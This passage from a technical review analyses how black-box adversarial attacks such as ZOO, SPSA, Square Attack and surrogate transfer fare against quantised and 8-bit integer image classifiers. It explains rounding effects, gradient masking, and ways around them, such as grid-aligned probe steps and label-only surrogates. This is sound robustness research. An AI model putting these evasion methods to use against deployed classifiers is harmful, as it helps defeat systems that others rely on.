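The random-direction attacks are less affected. NES multiplies normally distributed numbers by its step of 0.001, so a pixel value changes only if its random number exceeds 1.96 in size. About 5% do, or roughly 150 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, and each of these pixel values moves by one full level. SPSA's step of 0.01 equals 2.55 levels and rounds to 3, so every pixel value moves 18% further than the attacker assumes. On a linear function, this makes the estimates 18% too large but leaves their signs correct. An attacker who knows about the grid can avoid this error by using a step that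 is a whole multiple of 1/255.

Floating-point formats also round inputs to a grid. For pixel values between 0.5 and 1, the grid spacing in bfloat16 is 1/256, almost the same as in an 8-bit image. In float16 it is about 0.0005, which is still coarse enough for rounding to remove ZOO's probe around most values in that range.

### When the same input gives different outputs

The discussion so far has assumed that the model always returns the same output for the same input. But the order in which a computer adds floating-point numbers affects the last digits of the sum, and different chips and software libraries add in different orders. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, ran a small float32 network for CIFAR-10 on one Raspberry Pi with two software backends. The outputs differed on all 1,000 test images. On average, only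 the first 15 of the 23 mantissa bits agreed, although no predicted class changed.

For an output near 1, agreement to 15 bits means a difference of about 0.00003, which is about 500 times the rounding error of float32. If a service sent the two queries of a ZOO pair to different backends, this difference alone could shift the estimated slope by about 0.15. An attacker who always reaches the same backend avoids the problem, since four different Raspberry Pi boards running one backend gave identical outputs.

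Repeated runs on one graphics processor can also agree exactly. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), ten repeats of a language model's computation in float16 gave identical results on each of seven processor types. But one operation that *Mind the Gap* (2025) examined on AMD hardware gave three different results over 10,000 runs.

A busy service adds another source of variation because it processes several users' requests together, and the mix can change the order in which numbers are added. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran test prompts alongside random others and found significant variation in probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and much less near 0 or 1. For language models in bfloat16, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports standard deviations of roughly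 0.002 to 0.006 in the probability of the most likely next token when the batch size or the number of processors changed. These are about the size of one step of an 8-bit score. Image classifiers in float32 probably vary far less.

Such variation raises e and therefore the best probe step size. If it arises before the service rounds the score, it can also help the attacker by acting as dither, which makes averaging repeated queries useful.

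Integer models offer less of this accidental help, because sums of integers are the same in any order. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra's 8-bit version of the small network gave identical outputs in all five combinations of board and software. *MLVC* (2026), a study of a neural video codec, found that 8-bit results differ between platforms, mainly because manufacturers implement the rounding between layers differently. But an attacker who repeats a query on a single device would still usually get the same answer.

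### Lessons from tuning low-precision models

Researchers who train language models have recently run into the same problem. To save memory, they estimate gradients from differences in the loss instead of using backpropagation, shifting the weights along random directions much as NES and SPSA shift pixels. None of these methods is an attack, but this work tests the same kind of measurement because rounding makes the loss a staircase function of the weights. The person doing the tuning has an advantage over an attacker because they know the grid and can see where each weight lies on it.

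Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Quantized Neural Networks with Zeroth-Order Optimization*, avoid the grid by leaving the rounded weights fixed and perturbing the continuous scale factors that convert them back to ordinary numbers.

*QuZO* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) rounds the random direction to fit low-precision hardware. Using the same rounded direction to measure the slope and to update the weights introduces bias, because each rounding error is multiplied by itself and the squared errors do not average to zero. QuZO therefore rounds the direction independently for each use, going up or down at random with probabilities that preserve its mean. In a test on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, training with a single rounded direction failed to converge at 4 bits, while QuZO reached a loss similar to that of 8-bit training. At 8 bits the difference between the two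 methods was slight.

Unevenly spaced levels make it harder to choose a step. NF4, a widely used 4-bit format, spaces its levels more closely where weights are common. *Compander-Aligned Query Geometry for Quantized Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Shu and Zhu, 2026) proves that no single probe step can suit such a format everywhere. Where levels are far apart, both probes can round to the same value and the difference vanishes. Where they are close together, the probe spans many levels and adds unnecessary error from curvature. Rounding also changes each weight by a different amount, so the model moves in a different direction from the one the estimate assumes. The resulting squared error contains a term proportional to (Δ/h)², consistent with the bound Δ/(2h) for a single rounded score.

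Shu and Zhu transform the weights so that the levels become evenly spaced, then move every weight by exactly one level. Both probes land on the grid, so rounding doesn't change them. However, the step can no longer shrink below one level, which leaves some truncation error. With NF4 weights, this method beat QuZO on all six tasks for both language models tested. On a sentiment task, tuning the smaller model with QuZO, whose probes are unaligned, lowered its score from 60.1% to 50.9%, while tuning with aligned probes raised it to 71.3%. Shu and Zhu report no confidence intervals for these scores, but in separate synthetic tests they measured the rounding error directly and found it only in the methods with unaligned probes. For images, whose pixel levels are evenly spaced, the equivalent is SPSA with a step of exactly 1/255.

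*TerMeZO* (Sifaou, Katti and colleagues, 2026) studies the coarsest case, language models whose weights are only −1, 0 or 1. During tuning, the model keeps a high-precision copy of each weight and rounds it by comparing it with two thresholds. A small probe has no effect on a weight whose copy is far from both thresholds, so TerMeZO perturbs only the 5% of these weights that lie closest. On a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the score of a model with 3 billion parameters from 20.0% to 44.4%. Perturbing every weight raised it to 45.3%, less than one percentage point more. A black-box attacker cannot make the same selection, because they cannot see how far each activation is from its next threshold.

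## Experiments on networks with simulated quantisation

Researchers usually study quantised networks in simulation. The software rounds each weight or activation to an allowed level, but stores the result as a float32 number and does the arithmetic in floating point. *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* (2024) uses this method to test networks with 1 to 16 bits. In its 1-bit networks, a layer's weights take only two values, but each weight still occupies 32 bits. Simulation reproduces the staircase and allows backpropagation with the straight-through estimator, so researchers can run a white-box attack and a finite-difference attack on the same network and check whether the finite-difference attack missed misclassified inputs that the white-box attack found.

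### Binarised networks

Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, compared three versions of a small image network on MNIST. The first had full precision. The second restricted the weights and activations of its hidden layers to −1 and +1. The third was also binarised, but multiplied its hidden activations by a small learned scaling factor. They attacked all three with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient once by backpropagation and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. At ε = 0.3, accuracy for the largest networks was 17% with full precision, 78% with binarisation and 16% with binarisation and scaling.

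A scaling factor removed the whole advantage, although the activations still had only two levels. Galloway and colleagues traced the effect to the logits, which were about four times larger in an unscaled binary network than in the other two. Large logits push the softmax probabilities towards 0 and 1. The gradient of the usual training loss is proportional to the gap between those probabilities and the correct answer, so it vanishes when the network is very confident in the correct answer.

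A transfer attack supported this explanation. Galloway and colleagues trained a small surrogate model on the target's outputs, starting from only 150 images, and ran FGSM on the surrogate. The resulting images cut the unscaled binary network's accuracy to 39%, half its accuracy under the white-box attack. The attack was more effective without the network's gradients than with them, which is a standard sign of gradient masking. The full-precision network showed the opposite pattern, with 73% accuracy under transfer and 17% under the white-box attack.

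Galloway and colleagues suspected a second kind of masking, caused by discontinuous gradients. They trained a tiny network to compute the logical AND of two inputs, and its slope had sharp edges and peaks once they binarised a hidden layer. Such discontinuities may explain why some binary networks kept about 19% accuracy after 1,000 iterations of the Carlini-Wagner attack, while almost all full-precision networks were at zero after 100. The attack works on the logits, so it avoids the saturated softmax.

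Discontinuities are a greater problem for finite differences than saturation. ZOO's logarithms undo most of the saturation, but the attack has no way to handle a score that stays constant between two probes.

### Rounding the weights or the activations too

Bernhard and colleagues ran the most directly relevant experiment. They trained 1-, 2-, 3- and 4-bit networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of about 99,000 photographs of house numbers. For each bit width, they rounded only the weights in one network and both the weights and activations in another. They left the input and last layers unrounded in every network.

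They used five attacks. FGSM, its repeated version BIM (the basic iterative method) and SPSA could change each pixel value by at most 0.03. The Carlini-Wagner attack and ZOO had no such limit and looked for the smallest Euclidean change. Apart from FGSM, each attack ran on 1,000 random test images. These are the adversarial accuracies on CIFAR-10 for the networks with rounded weights and activations:

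| Attack | Full precision | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| FGSM | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| BIM | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| SPSA | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ZOO | 0 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

On the networks with only rounded weights, ZOO reduced accuracy to zero at every bit width on both datasets. The other four attacks also did about as well on those networks as on the full-precision one. Since the attack and its settings were the same, the difference must come from rounding the activations, apart from chance differences between separately trained networks.

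ZOO and the Carlini-Wagner attack differ mainly in how they get their gradients. Both minimise nearly the same objective with the same optimiser, learning rate and search over the constant c, but the Carlini-Wagner attack uses backpropagation with the straight-through estimator, while ZOO uses finite differences. On the 2-bit network, accuracy was 6% under the Carlini-Wagner attack and 83% under ZOO, so ZOO failed to find misclassified images that were close by. More iterations would probably not have helped, because Bernhard and colleagues saw almost no fall in adversarial accuracy when they ran the two attacks for 1,000 iterations instead of 100.

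On the 1-bit network, backpropagated gradients were misleading too. FGSM and BIM both left accuracy at 66%, so a hundred small steps with these gradients did no better than a single large one. SPSA, which has no access to gradients, left accuracy at 16%. On the networks with 2 to 4 bits, BIM worked well and only ZOO failed, so a network can pass a white-box test for gradient masking and still defeat a finite-difference attack.

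On SVHN, ZOO did even worse, leaving 0.82 at 1 bit and 0.93 or 0.94 at 2 to 4 bits. SPSA left 0.40, 0.14, 0.07 and 0.04 at 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits. Some of the 0.40 may reflect SPSA's limit of 0.03 on the change to each pixel value, because the Carlini-Wagner attack left only 0.06 on the 1-bit network, and the largest change to a pixel value in each of its successful images averaged 0.10.

The share of images ZOO broke depends on whether the researchers' random sample included images that the network already misclassified. Without any attack, the 2-bit CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 13% of test images. If the sample included such images, ZOO broke only about 4% of it on 2-bit CIFAR-10, and 1% or 2% on SVHN at 2 to 4 bits. If the sample excluded them, ZOO broke 17% on CIFAR-10 and 6% or 7% on SVHN. The transfer results suggest that the researchers excluded them at least in the transfer tests, since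 the full-precision CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 100% of one set of ZOO images but only 89% of ordinary test images.

### Why SPSA succeeded

SPSA's success may be partly due to its much larger probe step. Bernhard and colleagues suggest instead that its gradient estimates are better suited to noisy functions. The paper's appendix lists no probe step for ZOO, but the researchers ran Chen and colleagues' original code, so they presumably used its step of 0.0001, a hundredth of SPSA's.

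A rough count of the thresholds in the first layer shows how much this matters. That layer has 128 filters of 3 by 3 pixels, so one colour value feeds 9 × 128 = 1,152 activations. Suppose each activation has a slope of about 0.5 with respect to that value. The two ZOO probes are 0.0002 apart, so each activation moves by 0.0001. With 2 bits the levels are 1/3 apart, and the expected number of crossings is

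1,152 × 0.0001 × 3 ≈ 0.35

If the crossings are independent, about 70% of ZOO's probes cross no threshold in the first layer, so the score does not change. Most of the others cross just one, and the estimate then depends on whichever activation was nearest to a threshold. An SPSA probe moves all the inputs to the layer's 131,072 activations and, under the same assumption, crosses roughly 16,000 thresholds, so any single jump contributes little to the total.

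The same calculation gives ZOO about 0.8 crossings at 3 bits and 1.7 at 4 bits. These estimates fit the slow improvement in its results from 0.83 to 0.76 and then 0.73. They are meaningful only to an order of magnitude, because the real slopes are unknown and many activations sit at zero, where small changes have no effect.

With its usual 128 coordinates per round, 100 rounds and 10 values of c, ZOO could use 256,000 queries per image, while SPSA used at most 25,600. A lack of queries therefore does not explain ZOO's failure, and a programming error in SPSA is also an unlikely explanation. Bernhard and colleagues used the CleverHans library, whose developers later discussed a mistake that made SPSA's gradients 100 times too small. The developers concluded that the mistake should not matter, because the attack passes its gradients to Adam, which cancels out their overall scale.

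Running ZOO with a probe step of 0.01 and SPSA with a step of 0.0001 would separate the effect of step size from that of probing one pixel at a time, but Bernhard and colleagues did neither. Their results show that ZOO with its default step is unsuitable for these networks, but leave open whether one-pixel probes would have worked with a larger step.

### ZOO's small distortions

When ZOO did succeed on the networks with rounded activations, it often changed the image very little. On the 2-bit CIFAR-10 network, its successful images had an average Euclidean distortion of 0.13, compared with 0.60 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. Bernhard and colleagues conclude that the loss has no flat stretches or sharp jumps around these images, so ZOO measures the true gradient there, while the straight-through estimator only approximates it.

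But the two averages cover different images. The Carlini-Wagner average covers the 94% of images that the attack got misclassified, including difficult ones, while the ZOO average covers only 17%. If ZOO could break only images that were already close to a class boundary, its average would be low even with poor gradients. The average would be lower still if the sample included images that the network misclassified from the start, because these need no change. In that case, the 4% of images that ZOO itself broke would have an average distortion of about 0.55, close to the Carlini-Wagner figure.

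The shape of the changes also suggests easy images. If n pixel values all change by the same amount m, the Euclidean distortion is m√n, so squaring the ratio of the distortion to the largest change gives a rough estimate of how many values changed substantially. On the 2-bit network, ZOO's distortion is 0.13 and its largest change is 0.06, which gives about 5 pixel values. The estimate is about 225 for the Carlini-Wagner attack on the same network and 64 for ZOO at full precision. One would expect a count as low as 5 if ZOO received a useful estimate for only a few pixel values and left the others alone.

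The 4-bit network is hard to reconcile with Bernhard and colleagues' explanation. Its staircase is finer than the 2-bit network's, so finite differences should be more accurate, but ZOO's average distortion was 1.09, well above the Carlini-Wagner attack's 0.60. The 1-bit network fits their explanation better. ZOO succeeded on far more images there, with an average distortion of only 0.10. Many images may have been close to a boundary that the attack using straight-through gradients did not find. Comparing the two attacks on the same images would settle the question.

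### Repairing the gradients of binary networks

In *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, Gupta and Ajanthan (2022) worked out a detailed remedy for the white-box failures at 1 bit. They attacked binary networks for CIFAR-10 with 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) and a budget of 8/255. A full-precision ResNet-18 fell to 0% accuracy, but the version with binary weights kept 27% and the version with binary weights and activations kept 8.6%. A VGG-16 with binary weights and activations kept 78%, and still 59% after 20 random restarts.

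They then applied checks that Athalye and colleagues had proposed for finding false robustness:

- More iterations should make an attack stronger. On the binary networks they did not.
- A larger budget should also make it stronger, and here the results looked normal.
- A white-box attack should beat a transfer attack. On the binary networks, images crafted on a full-precision network did more damage.

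Gupta and Ajanthan put the failures down to a weak gradient signal. The gradient that PGD follows is the product of two factors, the gap between the predicted probabilities p and the correct answer y, and the slopes J of the logits with respect to the input. They multiply the logits by a positive number β before the softmax, which gives

gradient = β · (p(β) − y) · J

Multiplying the logits by a positive constant β doesn't change the ranking of the classes, so the network's prediction stays the same. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one's logit is higher by 20. In float32, its probability rounds to exactly 1, so the computed gradient is zero and gives the attack no direction. With β = 0.1, the lead falls to 2 and the probability to 0.88, which is 0.12 below 1. The gradient is now small but usable, and PGD uses only its signs.

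A very small β also shrinks the logit slopes, so β has to be chosen carefully. One proposed rule sets β to the inverse of the average singular value of J, which measures how strongly the network amplifies small input changes, and then lowers β if the top probability is still too close to 1. Another uses the β at which the gradient is most sensitive to changes in the input.

With either rule, PGD cut the accuracy of the binary-weight ResNet-18 from 27% to 0% and that of the VGG-16 with binary weights and activations from 78% to 0.02% or less. The repaired attack made little difference on networks trained to resist adversarial examples. Accuracy fell from 48.7% to 47.2% for a full-precision network under the first rule, and from 41.3% to 40.8% for a binary-weight one. The method therefore removes false robustness without much reducing robustness that seems real.

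These results appear to conflict with those of Bernhard and colleagues, who found no masking in networks where only the weights were rounded. The difference is probably due to the precision of the last layer. Gupta and Ajanthan binarised every layer, and their networks produced large logits. Bernhard and colleagues left the last layer at full precision and found that the logits varied about as much as in the full-precision network. Gupta and Ajanthan also saw no masking in binary ImageNet networks whose first and last layers had full precision.

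The activation function can also cause masking. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) compared two networks, both with 2-bit activations and both trained on adversarial examples. One used tanh, which flattens out at both ends, and kept 71% accuracy under a white-box attack but only 62% under a black-box one. The other used ReLU6, which is linear between 0 and 6, and kept 49% and 59% respectively. Only the tanh network's results suggest masking.

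This makes it risky to blame rounding whenever a quantised network resists a gradient attack. *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* blames rounding for resistance to FGSM, but in its CIFAR-10 results the adversarial accuracy under FGSM rises from 0.14 at 1 bit to 0.37 at 16 bits, compared with 0.12 at full precision. At 16 bits the levels are only about 0.000015 apart, so rounding should matter least there. The quantisation method also clips activations to between 0 and 1 at every bit width, which seems a more likely cause. The Carlini-Wagner attack left at most 0.1% accuracy on all these networks, though it needed more distortion at 1 bit, 0.82 on average compared with 0.11 at full precision. The paper describes this as a degree of resilience, but the straight-through gradients may have been poor at 1 bit.

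Rescaling the logits by β does not help a finite-difference attack when both probes return the same logits, because their difference is zero for any β. Square Attack, which uses no gradients and searches by changing random square patches of the image, left the same ResNet-18 with 0.4% accuracy when only the weights were binary, but 21% when the activations were binary too. The repaired PGD left less than 0.1% accuracy.

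### An 8-bit network without masking

Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, found no masking at all in 8-bit networks. They studied models that decode brain signals, recorded with 22 electrodes, to tell which of four movements a person is imagining. They attacked the models with 20-step PGD and five random restarts, with a budget of 0.005 on inputs scaled to a standard range. On one compact design, EEGNet, the results were:

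| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 57.39% | 22.83% |
| 8 bits, rounded after training | 57.42% | 22.57% |
| 8 bits, trained with rounding | 57.45% | 22.52% |

Rehman and Shafique crafted the attack on the full-precision model and transferred it to the model rounded after training, which left accuracy at 22.78%. Attacking the rounded model directly was slightly more effective, leaving accuracy at 22.57%, as expected if the gradients are sound. The two models' gradients pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.998 (1 means identical directions). In Bernhard and colleagues' networks with 1 to 4 bits, the similarity to the full-precision gradients was close to 0, and attacks transferred poorly.

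Bit width is probably the main reason for this contrast. Over the same range, 8-bit levels are 17 times closer together than 4-bit ones, so 8-bit rounding hardly changes the function the network computes. Bernhard and colleagues also trained each quantised network separately, while Rehman and Shafique rounded the full-precision model, with or without further training. Separately trained networks can have quite different gradients even without rounding.

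Rehman and Shafique gave PGD the straight-through gradients and ran no finite-difference attack. Their finding that 8-bit rounding leaves a model as vulnerable as before is good evidence about the model, but it does not show whether the rounding would hinder ZOO. If the image network in the threshold count above had 8-bit activations, a ZOO probe would cross about 29 first-layer thresholds instead of 0.35. So ZOO might do much better on a simulated 8-bit network than on a 2-bit one, if the network's input and scores keep their full precision.

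### What simulation leaves out

A device that computes only with integers usually rounds both the input and the scores, but Bernhard and colleagues rounded neither. Rounding the input to 8 bits would have erased most of ZOO's probes, and rounding the scores to 8 bits would have hidden many of the jumps in the activations.

Rehman and Shafique ran their rounded models on real hardware, the Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer. The predicted classes matched the simulation in about 97% to 98% of cases for EEGNet and 95% for a second design, on both ordinary and attacked inputs. But the software used 8-bit arithmetic where it could and float32 elsewhere, including in one of EEGNet's main layers, so they caution against treating the test as "a fully integer implementation". Agreement on the predicted class is also a weak test here, because the scores can still differ, as they did between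 the two software backends on the Raspberry Pi.

Devices also differ in how they round between layers, so a simulation that sums in floating point may put an activation just below a threshold when the device puts it just above. In a related criticism, Huckelberry and colleagues say that earlier work on quantised models applied existing attacks without considering weaknesses specific to the hardware.

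## Tests on 8-bit and 16-bit integer models for microcontrollers

ZOO does even worse against integer models than against the simulated networks, and on one 8-bit image classifier it failed completely. Other attacks fooled the same classifier with very small changes to the images, so ZOO's failure is poor evidence that the model is robust.

### How a network runs on integers alone

A microcontroller is a cheap, low-power chip with little memory, and many microcontrollers have no hardware for floating-point arithmetic. Networks for these chips therefore usually store every number as an integer of 8 or 16 bits. Because different parts of a network need different ranges, the input, the weights and each layer's output all have their own scale S and zero point Z. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, give the rule for converting an ordinary number x to an integer q:

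q = clip(round(x/S) + Z, q_min, q_max)

The scale S is the quantisation step, the zero point Z is the integer that represents zero, and clipping keeps q between −128 and 127 for 8 bits. The formula S·(q − Z) converts q back to a real value.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, with S = 1/255 and Z = −128. A pixel value of 0.4 becomes 102 − 128 = −26. A weight of 0.8 with a scale of 0.01 and a zero point of 0 becomes 80. The chip computes (−26 + 128) × 80 = 8,160, which represents 8,160 × 0.01/255 = 0.32. It adds many such products exactly in a 32-bit integer, then rounds the total to the scale of the layer's output. If that scale is 6/255 and this is the only product, the result is level 14, or 0.329.

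Every layer rounds its output, including the layer that produces the final probabilities. TensorFlow Lite Micro, Google's software for running networks on microcontrollers, returns 8-bit probabilities in multiples of 1/256 and 16-bit ones in multiples of 1/32,768. In an 8-bit model, any class probability below 1/512 rounds to zero.

### ZOO on three image tasks

Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, compared floating-point (float-32), 16-bit (int-16) and 8-bit (int-8) versions of three small networks. One classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, one decides whether a photograph contains a person, and one identifies diseases of coffee plants. They trained each network in floating point, then rounded it. They ran two score-based attacks, ZOO and Square Attack, and two label-only attacks, Boundary Attack and GeoDA. They kept each attack's settings the same for all three versions of a network.

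These are the accuracies under ZOO, with the accuracy before the attack in brackets:

| Task | Float-32 | Int-16 | Int-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 24.7% (88.3%) | 72.0% (88.2%) | 87.5% (87.5%) |
| Person detection | 54.0% (91.3%) | 69.0% (91.0%) | 84.0% (91.0%) |
| Coffee plants | 92.0% (97.0%) | 80.0% (97.0%) | 97.0% (97.0%) |

ZOO did not reduce the accuracy of the int-8 CIFAR-10 model, which stayed at 87.5%. The average distortion was zero, so the images ZOO returned were identical to the originals. Huckelberry and colleagues list the same result in their comparison of attacks, but they took it from Costa and Pinto and did not run ZOO themselves.

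ZOO also had a small query budget. On CIFAR-10 it ran for 10 rounds with each of 5 values of the constant c. At the usual 128 coordinates per round, this comes to 12,800 queries per image, compared with up to 2.3 million in Chen and colleagues' original experiments. Costa and Pinto had intended each attack to push the float-32 model's accuracy below that of random guessing, which is 10%, 50% and 25% on the three tasks, but ZOO did not do so on any of them.

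### Can input rounding alone explain the failure?

Rounding the input to 8 bits erases any probe smaller than half a level, or about 0.002. Costa and Pinto list ZOO's rounds and search steps but not its probe step. They ran the attack from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library whose default probe step is 0.0001. If they kept this default, rounding would have erased every probe from an original CIFAR-10 image, and ZOO would never have changed the image. This prediction matches the int-8 CIFAR-10 result exactly.

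In the int-16 model, the rounding of activations and scores must cause most of the rise in accuracy under ZOO, from 24.7% to 72.0%. With 16 bits the input levels are only about 0.00003 apart, so the two probes are six or seven levels apart and input rounding changes the estimate by 15% at most.

Square Attack keeps a random change only if the loss improves. In one version, each pixel value could change by up to 0.015, or nearly four 8-bit levels, which is too large for input rounding to erase. This cut the float-32 CIFAR-10 model to 6.1% accuracy but left the int-8 model at 82.3%. Rounded scores are a likely cause of the difference. When an 8-bit model is very confident, most small changes to the image leave all its reported probabilities the same, so the attack cannot distinguish helpful changes from useless ones.

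ZOO did change images on the other two int-8 models, with an average Euclidean distortion of 1.95 on person detection and 1.18 on coffee plants. This is possibly because these images are larger than those in CIFAR-10. By default, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox first runs ZOO on a copy of each image shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Resizing creates pixel values between the 8-bit levels, and a tiny probe from one of these values sometimes crosses a rounding threshold.

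Input rounding is therefore probably enough to explain why ZOO failed completely on CIFAR-10 at 8 bits, but the attack might still have failed without it. Running ZOO again with a probe step of 1/255 would test this, because each probe would then move the pixel value by exactly one level. Any remaining failure would have to come from the activations, the scores or the small number of queries.

### Most gradient entries were zero even in floating point

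Costa and Pinto also estimated gradients by finite differences on the three CIFAR-10 models and counted the entries that were exactly zero. On average, 70.20% of entries were zero for float-32, 72.68% for int-16 and 88.18% for int-8. They conclude that quantisation makes gradient masking more likely.

The first number is surprising because the float-32 model has no deliberate rounding. It probably arose because the model was very confident on many images. Float-32 numbers just below 1 are 0.00000006 apart. Suppose there are two classes, the top one has a probability of 0.9999, and its lead in logits rises by 1 per unit of some pixel's value. Between two probes 0.0002 apart, the probability changes by only 0.00000002, a third of the gap, so about two thirds of such estimates are zero. Taking logarithms, as ZOO does, avoids most of this loss, but Costa and Pinto do not say whether they did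 so here.

Misclassified images may have added to the total number of zero gradient estimates. ZOO's loss stops changing once the attack has succeeded, so if this loss was used on all test images, the 11.7% that the float-32 model already gets wrong would have produced only zeros.

The share of non-zero entries is therefore more informative. It fell from 29.8% in float-32 to 27.3% in int-16 and 11.8% in int-8. The small drop at int-16 cannot explain the large rise in accuracy under ZOO. Perhaps the non-zero estimates often had the wrong size or sign, or the measurement used a different probe step from the attack.

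The int-8 share also suggests that the measurement used a step other than 0.0001. If ZOO's probes had started from original images with that step, all of the entries would have been zero, not 88%. So the measurement confirms that lower precision produces more zeros, but it probably does not show what ZOO received.

### The exception on coffee plants

Quantisation did not always protect the model against ZOO. On coffee plants, accuracy under attack was 92.0% for the float-32 model but 80.0% for the int-16 model. The attack also changed the images more for the int-16 model, with an average Euclidean distortion of 6.82 compared with 3.02 for the float-32 model.

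Exploding estimates could have caused this. The constant c, which weights ZOO's loss against the distance from the original image, started at only 0.01, and ZOO had just two search steps to adjust it. If the loss has a very small slope, the distance term soon pulls each pixel back towards its original value. An estimate that is far too large can outweigh this pull and push the pixel further away. On person detection, ZOO also distorted the images more at int-16 than at float-32 (6.60 against 4.48), although it fooled the int-16 model less often.

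Chance may also have contributed. All the ZOO accuracies on these two tasks are whole percentages, which suggests that the researchers used about 100 images. The difference on coffee plants would then be 12 images.

### The int-8 model was still easy to fool

The other attacks show that there were misclassified images close to the originals. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10. For the last column, Costa and Pinto made the images on the float-32 model, converted them to 8 bits and gave them to the int-8 model.

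| Attack | Float-32, direct | Int-16, direct | Int-8, direct | Int-8, images made on float-32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 24.7% | 72.0% | 87.5% | 39.6% |
| Square (Euclidean limit) | 47.3% | 46.6% | 67.8% | 56.3% |
| Square (limit per pixel value) | 6.1% | 16.4% | 82.3% | 29.9% |
| Boundary | 7.7% | 8.0% | 6.5% | 69.7% |
| GeoDA | 11.0% | 22.0% | 13.0% | 66.2% |

Both score-based attacks fooled the int-8 model more often with images made on another model than when they queried it directly. The images ZOO made on the float-32 model reduced the int-8 model's accuracy to 39.6%, so ZOO's search range did contain images that the int-8 model misclassifies, but ZOO could not find them using that model's rounded outputs. Costa and Pinto also regard such gaps as a sign of gradient masking.

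The label-only attacks show the opposite pattern. Boundary Attack left the int-8 model with 6.5% accuracy when it queried that model directly, but 69.7% when the images came from the float-32 model. The attack uses only whether the predicted class has changed, so rounded scores do not distort its search. It stops just past the boundary of the model it is attacking, and another model with a slightly different boundary will often still classify the image correctly.

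On person detection, both label-only attacks failed at every precision, including float-32, so quantisation was not the cause.

### Does quantisation move the boundary further away?

Boundary Attack had to change images much more to fool the int-8 models. Its average Euclidean distortion on CIFAR-10 was 0.19 for float-32, 0.21 for int-16 and 1.38 for int-8. On coffee plants the figures were 7.15, 8.69 and 25.56, and GeoDA's distances also grew. Costa and Pinto conclude that lower precision increases the average distance from an image to the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. They conclude that this makes int-8 models generally more robust. They also cite a geometric model in which lower weight precision has this effect.

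But an attack gives only an upper limit on that distance. If it finds a misclassified image 1.38 away, there may be another one much closer. Costa and Pinto's own transfer results show that there usually was. They ran AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, on the float-32 CIFAR-10 model and allowed each pixel value to change by 0.004, just over one 8-bit level. These images left the int-8 model at 9.8% accuracy. After conversion to 8 bits, each of the 3,072 pixel values differs from the original by at most one level, so the Euclidean distance is at most

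√3,072 × 1/255 ≈ 0.22

For about 90% of the images, then, the int-8 model misclassifies some input within a distance of 0.22 from the original, less than a sixth of the average reported for Boundary Attack. On images of coffee plants, AutoAttack could change each value by up to 0.009, which rounds to two levels and limits the distance to at most about 3.0. Accuracy still fell to 9.5%, whereas the average distance for Boundary Attack was 25.56. Most of the extra distance must therefore come from Boundary Attack's search stopping too early. The attack approaches the original image in small steps, and rounding to an 8-bit input may erase the smallest of them.

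The second argument for a greater distance is based on DeepFool, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the label. DeepFool images made on the float-32 CIFAR-10 model reduced that model's accuracy to 6.6%, the int-16 model's to 46.1% and the int-8 model's to 78.4%. Costa and Pinto take this as a sign that the boundary is further away at lower precision. However, the average DeepFool change was about 0.001 per pixel value, half of what it needs to survive 8-bit rounding. Rounding would therefore have removed much of the attack before the int-8 model received the image. A 16-bit input keeps the changes, but DeepFool stops just past the float-32 model's boundary, so a slight shift in the boundary can undo the attack.

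*On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* reports a much weaker trend in simulated networks. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner attack's average distance was 0.111 at full precision, 0.155 at 8 bits and 0.112 at 16 bits. Boundary Attack's distances were 2.39, 2.90 and 2.80, but it ran for only 12 iterations and was still far from the nearest misclassified image. On MNIST, Boundary Attack's distances were shorter at 8 and 16 bits than at full precision. A small increase at 8 bits is plausible, but the sevenfold increase in the microcontroller experiment is probably not real.

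### Training a surrogate on the model's labels

If a model's scores are too coarse for finite differences, an attacker can use the model only as a source of labels. Huckelberry and colleagues did this with int-8 models for CIFAR-10 and person detection:

1. They gave the target 50,000 images and recorded the class it predicted for each.
2. They trained a larger full-precision surrogate model on these images and labels for 10 epochs, starting from a network already trained on ImageNet.
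3. They attacked the surrogate with FGSM and PGD, using ordinary backpropagation, and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8/255.
4. They gave the resulting images to the target.

The surrogate does not round its activations, so its gradients are usable. The changes are also large enough to survive the target's input rounding, because 8/255 is eight full levels.

The CIFAR-10 surrogates agreed with the int-8 target on about 83% of images. This was enough for PGD to cut the target's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%, and for FGSM to cut it to 50.0%. The attacker saw no scores, which is realistic because few microcontroller devices reveal them. Less realistically, the attacker had 50,000 images from the target's own training set. With other photographs, the surrogates would probably have copied the target less closely.

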